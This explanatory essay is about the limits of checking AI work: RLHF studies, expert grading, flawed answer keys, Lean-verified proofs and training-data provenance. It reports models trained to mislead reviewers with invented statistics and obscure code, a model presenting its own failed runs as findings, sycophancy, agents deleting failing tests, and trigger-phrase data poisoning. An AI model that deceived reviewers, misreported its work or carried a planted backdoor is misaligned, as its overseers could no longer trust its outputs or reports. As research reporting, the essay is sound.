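In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. They used two small models. One answered two-choice questions about stories averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems.

They trained the story model with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other from a website where users compare chatbots on any subject. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated what would satisfy reviewers, who in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

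Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, reviewed the answers to questions about stories, and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students reviewed the programs. The freelancers had three minutes for each question and could consult the text, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

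| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Reviewers' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become lazier.

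The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so reviewers relied on running tests. One of its programs passed every test its reviewer wrote, but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's activations. They adapted a method that detects planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these programs. When they instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. So where a task has a reliable test, developers can avoid much of this problem by rewarding success on the test instead of approval.

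### The dispute over the result

The story experiments have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code after noticing that their own copy of the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They found that the training program cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, and that the reward model received none of the story. An AI model that compared the full and shortened stories classified 86 to 88 percent of the questions as no longer answerable.

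The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could only score arguments on how good they sounded. Chandna and colleagues report that the original team considers the limited information realistic, because people often cannot check a long source. They reply that the original paper never mentions these choices and presents its setup as standard practice.

They then repeated the story experiment based on general preferences, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward by getting worse at the task. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original pattern still did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but doesn't fully explain why the original model learned to mislead.

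Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with human reviewers. Nothing they found contradicts the original result that reviewers approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but how often ordinary training, without these faults, produces such models is now in doubt.

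There is other evidence that training a model to win approval can make it less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made small Llama models more indifferent to whether their statements were true. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made it extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." A person needed no expertise to see what was wrong with that answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real, but they attribute such cases to training on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from training on the judgments of hired reviewers.

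### Where experts still see the faults

Wen's reviewers had only a few minutes and were not leading specialists. Experts who know the work well and take their time can still find many faults in the best models' work. The research group Epoch AI tested this using tasks from its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

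In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. Fable 5.1, for example, crammed so much into one chart that it was hard to understand.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens to finish. As a result, 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might have believed it, since models do fail at some tasks. To catch the mistake, a reviewer had to check the experiment's setup and know what a sensible token limit would be.

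*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, published in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The graders therefore saw a large difference that did not show up in standard tests.

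This is good evidence that checking by experts still works in at least one field. It doesn't show how many faults the experts overlooked, because a score based on their judgment includes only the faults they noticed. To measure the rest, Epoch would need tasks with known errors, or a later outcome to compare with the grades. The experts' advantage may not last long. The best average score rose from 65 to 82 percent between the two rounds, which were published about a month apart. Epoch had already dropped one charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

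### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers often compare a system's answers with a key that experts wrote in advance, instead of judging each answer themselves. But experts make mistakes in answer keys. In GPQA, the specialists who checked the questions disagreed with the key about a third of the time, and some later accepted that they had been wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions released in 2025, had more serious problems. FutureHouse (2025), a non-profit research organisation, used an AI research agent and human experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers. The exam's creators later ran their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts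 disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. The original reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The creators probably made this worse by accepting only questions that leading AI models had failed, because a model can "fail" by giving a correct answer that differs from a wrong key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950. The filter removes 760 good questions and leaves 190, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones. About 21 percent of the exam's questions then have wrong keys, compared with 5 percent of those submitted.

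If an exam's answer key is wrong on 18 percent of the questions, a system that answered everything correctly would score about 82 percent. A less accurate system could score higher by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

### Systems better than the best experts

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this problem gets worse as systems overtake the best people. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this would have started to fail, because the move a grandmaster preferred was not always the one that won. We can still rank chess programs reliably by having them play each other and counting wins, but most other work has no equivalent test.

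Manheim's medical example is a system that finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If the answer key comes from doctors, the finding counts as an error, so the system's score falls as it gets better at detecting cancer. A visible tumour might prove the system right a year later, but only if someone goes back to compare, which Manheim thinks is unlikely. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If the system recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

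In the earlier example, this would lead the reviewer to reject some correct answers because they looked wrong. If the reviewer accepted only half of the correct answers and still accepted 40 percent of the wrong ones, 30 correct and 16 wrong answers would pass. About 35 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong, and users would also lose 30 correct answers on questions where the system knew more than the reviewer.

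Medicine is not the strongest case for Manheim's argument, because medical outcomes are often measurable. A hospital could follow up the patients whose scans the system flagged. A randomised trial could show whether patients live longer when treated according to the system's recommendations, even if no doctor understood those recommendations. Manheim accepts that outcomes can in principle reveal such ability, and says accident counts already do so for self-driving cars. But trials are slow, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve one for a treatment that every expert believes is dangerous.

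The argument is stronger for work with no later outcome to measure, such as deciding whether a legal settlement is fair. If a system came to judge such questions better than every lawyer, the lawyers would see only that it disagreed with them, as they would if it judged worse.

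## Answers that can be verified without being understood

An AI system can often give mathematicians a proof that a computer checks step by step, so they can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Lawyers who disagree with an AI system about a fair settlement have no such check and can't prove which side is right.

### How a certificate replaces expertise

A certificate is extra material, delivered with an answer, that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer is correct. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 isn't prime. Anyone who can multiply can check this without knowing number theory or how an AI system found the factors.

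The proof in a mathematics paper is a weaker certificate because it leaves out steps that other specialists can fill in. Only those specialists can check it, and they sometimes miss errors. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic. People could in theory check one by hand, but it has so many steps that they use a computer (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

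A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. More than 700 people have contributed to its library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement, which is the exact claim, and a proof. This example shows that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number:

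```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  exact ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces *n*, which can be any whole number from 0 upwards. The second line is the claim that *n* + *n* = 2 × *k* for some number *k*. The third line is the proof, which uses *n* itself as *k* and then calls `omega`, a program that finds proofs of simple arithmetic facts, to show that *n* + *n* = 2 × *n*. The proof covers every value of *n*, which testing could not do even with a million values.

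Lean expands these lines into a detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step according to fixed logical rules. If the author changed the 2 in the second line to a 3, the kernel would reject any proof, because 1 + 1 is not a multiple of 3. As long as the kernel works correctly, Lean can't accept a false theorem, even if `omega` has a bug or the person or AI model that wrote the proof made a mistake. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this division between untrusted proofs and a small trusted kernel as a natural fit for AI.

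Formal proofs took so much labour that, until recently, few people wrote them. Hales cites the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

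De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, and the proof's error was in that part. The proof also passed nanoda, a kernel that another programmer had written independently, because Kumar used a week-old copy with a different bug that made it check the same part inadequately. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the error got past both kernels, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

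A few days after the disproof appeared, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura's account, two days later, gave some evidence that independent checkers can catch such errors. It reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

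Lean now ships with four extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. If standard set theory is consistent, that proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Lean's developers therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way for both kernels to accept an invalid proof.

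### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. Because the zeta function encodes the prime numbers, this would limit how far the number of primes up to any given size can stray from its expected value. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files, with no conventional paper. The archive contains about 17 million lines of Lean, with some 819,000 theorems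 and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge didn't publish it.

Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Their checks answered four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier.

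People first have to check whether the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind. Alpöge had used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

Next, the code has to compile, which means Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. Compiling requires no knowledge of number theory, but it can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

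The third check is whether the code proves that exact statement. An author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that the final theorem looks right but means something else. The communities put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Kernels can't make this check. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built tiny Lean files that appear to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of them used altered definitions. Every kernel accepted those three because the proofs were valid for the altered meanings, so only someone who read the definitions could see the trick.

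The last question is whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did con-leche, con-ron and several checkers other people had written in different programming languages. They worked from an exported file containing only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. Another kernel, Nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Claude had also helped to find the proof,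 but the results of the checks came from the kernels rather than from Claude Code, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The next day, Rubinstein reported that the short version had passed a comparison with the original statements and that six kernels had accepted it in a five-hour run. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the short version in about five working weeks, but might still not understand the argument.

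Another event on 20 November shows how much difference the formal proof made. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months before Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it that day. About eight hours later, he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's draft was far shorter than Alpöge's proof and was meant for human readers, but it had no certificate, so its readers had to judge the mathematics themselves.

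### What nobody could yet explain

Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge wrote in a note that the argument came from a method that had worked for a simpler version of the problem, and credited Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it. Alpöge also admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

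Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, is a 265-page working draft that covers only the original Riemann hypothesis. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader of the whole guide can therefore follow the last part of the argument, but must rely on the Lean proof for the rest.

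These gaps don't make the theorem any less certain. A mathematician who has already proved that some result follows from the Riemann hypothesis can now treat that result as proved, without understanding Alpöge's proof. But one who wants to use the proof's methods on another problem needs to know which ideas make it work and why. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still had neither a complete human explanation nor recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for it.

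### Proofs that experts have read

Experts have examined some other recent AI proofs more fully. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Clay prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also objected that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. A kernel can't detect this kind of fault, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas.

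Experts got further in understanding a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, an ordinary computer doesn't need exponentially more reads of the data than a quantum computer. A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

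Conferences now have to decide how much understanding to require of authors. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

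The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions, even with the limit of five. Reviewers can use a certificate to confirm that a result is true, but they still have to judge whether it is new and interesting, so computer-checked proofs remove only part of the extra work.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

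A specification states exactly what an output must satisfy. For a mathematical theorem, it is the formal statement. A kernel confirms that a proof establishes this statement, but people have to confirm that the statement is the right one. Buzzard gives an example in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more.

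The real theorem covers only positive whole numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a valid proof makes the real theorem look settled.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an AI system turned a false claim into a true one when translating it into Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 3² × 5 = 45. The system declared *x* to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent whose formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but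 were faithful to the originals only 60.5 percent of the time.

Some statements take a lot of reading to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a major branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them AI-generated. Buzzard, writing on Xena, had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions, but considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were right, presumably because wrong definitions would probably have made the theorem false. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because people had vetted its short statement in advance.

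Readers also have to check which theorem a certificate proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it had.

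A written proof may contain mistakes even when Lean has verified the main theorem. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a correct theorem about the expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a faulty proof that factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the factorised one equals −1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean verified the theorem without checking the faulty written proof.

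They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching Lean result needs five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't guarantee the paper's written argument, not that the paper is wrong. This makes no difference to someone who needs only the theorem, but someone who wants to learn the method or reuse an intermediate result has to check the paper as well.

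### What a proof about software guarantees

Software can also come with a certificate if someone can state exactly what the program should do. For decades, producing one was too expensive for most projects. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code but took years of expert work to specify and prove correct.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. They automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*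 (2026) puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines in Rocq, another proof assistant. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test programs across the 123 libraries. They guarantee that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. No amount of testing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

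The guarantee doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or larger inputs. It also holds only for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system, so it depends on that model being accurate. And it doesn't show that the libraries produce correct results, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass as long as it never crashed.

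RISC-V chips are much less common than x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two security firms believe is the first published proof covering the whole behaviour of a Linux program on an x86 chip. Like Anthropic's proofs, it concerns the compiled program that the machine runs, so a compiler bug can't undermine it.

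Working from the compiled program also avoids asking an AI model to describe the software in formal language. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps several copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, so any proof about it would have applied to the paper's design, whether or not Etcd worked.

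Proofs can be very effective within their stated limits. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. An AI agent put the program through 105 million test runs and found no memory faults in its code.

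The agent did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The other was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing an enormous amount of data, and the program would crash when it tried to set aside enough memory.

The theorem about compression would also be true of a program that returned its input unchanged. Lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method, but the example shows why Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the property they proved. Keles argues that AI has made naming the property more important. When proofs took years, researchers had their reputations to protect and other experts examined their specifications. Now people can produce far more proofs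 than those experts can review.

### Work that has no formal specification

Some specifications take almost no work to write. "Never crashes" is a reasonable requirement for most software, and in translation between formal languages, the original can serve as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes the translation of 1,276 statements from a textbook. Software generated every specification automatically, and AI models produced 97 percent of the translations and their proofs without human help.

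Most work can't be specified precisely enough for a proof to show that it is right. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe precisely, and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists. Somebody could prove that every button on a screen responds to a click, but not that people will find the screen easy to use. An essay, a diagnosis or a business plan is even harder to specify.

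Partial specifications can help. In the tax example, software could check whether an answer mentions the date after which Anna would lose her tax break, but only if someone who knew the date mattered had added it to the specification.

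## Training on more than any person could read or experience

When nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good, it helps to know where the answer came from. A patient who doubts a doctor's advice can ask which study it rests on. A language model often can't reliably answer that question, and its developers may not know either, because the model learned from far more text than they could read.

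### How long the reading would take

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 205,000 years, or more than 2,500 lifetimes of 80 years. Even 10,000 people sharing the work, each reading for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 90 years.

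More recent figures for text are similar. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of two models, and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports more than 35 trillion. Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens, but these include images, audio and video, so the total can't be converted into reading time. Epoch AI has estimated that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, 36 trillion tokens in spring 2025 would have grown to more than 130 trillion a year later, far more than any of these newer figures. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their token counts.

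People can't read all the training data, so developers use software to label it. Alibaba's developers used software to label more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject, safety and other attributes, then used the labels to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. If the software mislabelled one token in a thousand, the mislabelled text would take about 170 years to read.

Some training text has no human author. Tramel (2026), who keeps a table of open models and their training data, lists one called Trinity Large that trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its makers used machines to generate over 8 trillion tokens of text for the dataset. A person may have written the instructions for producing that text, but nobody has read more than a tiny part of it.

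### What outsiders can find out

Most people who want to check a model can't even search its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models that anyone can download. None came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's training data along with its weights and training code.

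A typical description of training data is very short. Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling, *Inkling-NVFP4*, states that the data came from public sources and third parties or was synthetic, and that processing may have included removing duplicates and low-quality material. A reader couldn't tell from this whether Inkling had learned from a particular medical journal.

Outsiders sometimes try to infer what a model was trained on from the model itself. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) estimates how often a model saw certain tokens in training, using statistics about text and the size of the numbers that the model stores for each token. Such an estimate can suggest that a model saw very little of some kind of text, but it can't identify the documents the model did see. The paper also notes that Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 models still had no technical report on the main preprint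 server in November 2026.

### Recall and reasoning

Without a list of what a model was trained on, it is hard to tell whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions on a test were on a website in the training data. A model that remembers those 30 answers and can work out half of the other 70 will score 65 percent. On an equally difficult test whose questions were not in the training data, it would score 50 percent, but someone who saw only the first score could not know that.

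Testers can change the names and numbers in a question and see whether the model still gets it right. If it fails, it was probably relying on memory. If it succeeds, it may have reasoned from scratch or applied a method it remembered from a similar problem. Students often apply remembered methods, which is good enough for routine work. The difference matters more when the problem is new, because there may be no similar example to remember.

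Developers can also search the training data for the question. A match shows that the model could have remembered the answer. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the data might contain the same question in different words or in one of 118 other languages.

### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens. The tool needs access to the full training data, so it works for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models but not for most others.

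The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Tramel puts the main training mix for OLMo 3 at 5.9 trillion tokens. A list that long can be searched in about 43 halvings.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes through the process for a short biography of the singer Celine Dion that a model had written:

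1. The program splits the biography into tokens.
2. Starting from each token that begins a word, it finds the longest stretch of text that also appears, word for word, in the training data.
3. It adjusts the ends of each stretch so that they don't break up words.
4. It discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one.

One of the remaining stretches is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". OLMoTrace then retrieves the training documents that contain these stretches and ranks them by relevance. A user can read these documents to see, for example, whether the model repeated a claim from an unreliable website.

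Searching the training data for phrases from a model's answer shows where the same words appear, but not where the model learned the fact. Hundreds of pages may describe Celine Dion's victory in the Eurovision Song Contest, and the model could have learned about it from a French article that shares no phrase with its answer. If the developers had removed any one of these pages, the answer would probably have been the same.

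Exact matching also fails when a model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks the matching text into short pieces that also appear in many unrelated programs, so someone could hide a copied program just by renaming its variables.

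### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions, a statistical method, can in principle connect an answer with a document that shares none of its words. They estimate how the answer's probability would change if the model had trained slightly more on that document. Measuring the change directly would require retraining the model for each document, which isn't feasible for billions of documents.

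The calculation uses two long lists, each with one number for every weight in the model. The list *d* describes the small change to the weights that would best improve the model's predictions of the document. The list *g* describes the change that would most increase the probability of the answer. If the two changes point in similar directions, learning from the document made the answer likelier. The estimate is

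influence ≈ *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *d*,

where *H* is a table recording how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change to the weights. Without *H*, the formula would just multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a table with a billion billion entries. Researchers use approximations instead. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to models with up to 52 billion weights. The passages that most influenced an answer often just shared phrases with it in the smaller models, but were more often related to it in theme in the largest. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so even a perfect calculation might produce a list of thousands of documents that each contributed a little.

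Such estimates are also hard to check. *TRAK* (2023), which presents a method that needs less computation, describes one test. Researchers train a model further on a set of article abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards. They then check whether the tracing method can find the abstracts that state those facts.

That test works because somebody wrote each fact down in a recognizable place, but much of what people want to trace has no such source. If an agent habitually deletes failing tests, for instance, there may be no document that recommends it. The habit could come from thousands of examples of sloppy programming, or from later training that rewarded the agent whenever no test failed. A tool that searches only the training text would miss the second cause.

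### Small amounts of poisoned data

Even if people could read every document, they might not recognize the ones that matter. Someone who wants to tamper with a model can put text on public websites and hope that developers collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents such an attacker needs hardly changes with the size of the dataset. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack.

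Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and added poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. About 250 of them were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. The models otherwise behaved normally, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have noticed nothing wrong.

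For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the dataset. If an average document is 1,000 tokens long, the dataset has about 260 million documents. An inspector who spent about three months of full-time work reading 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

A simple filter could remove this poison because gibberish is easy to detect, but a more careful attacker would write text that looks normal. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models, since a dataset of 36 trillion tokens is about 140 times larger than the largest that Souly and colleagues used. They found the same pattern when they added poison during fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task.

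Studies from 2026, including *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* by Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Data that looks harmless because it is

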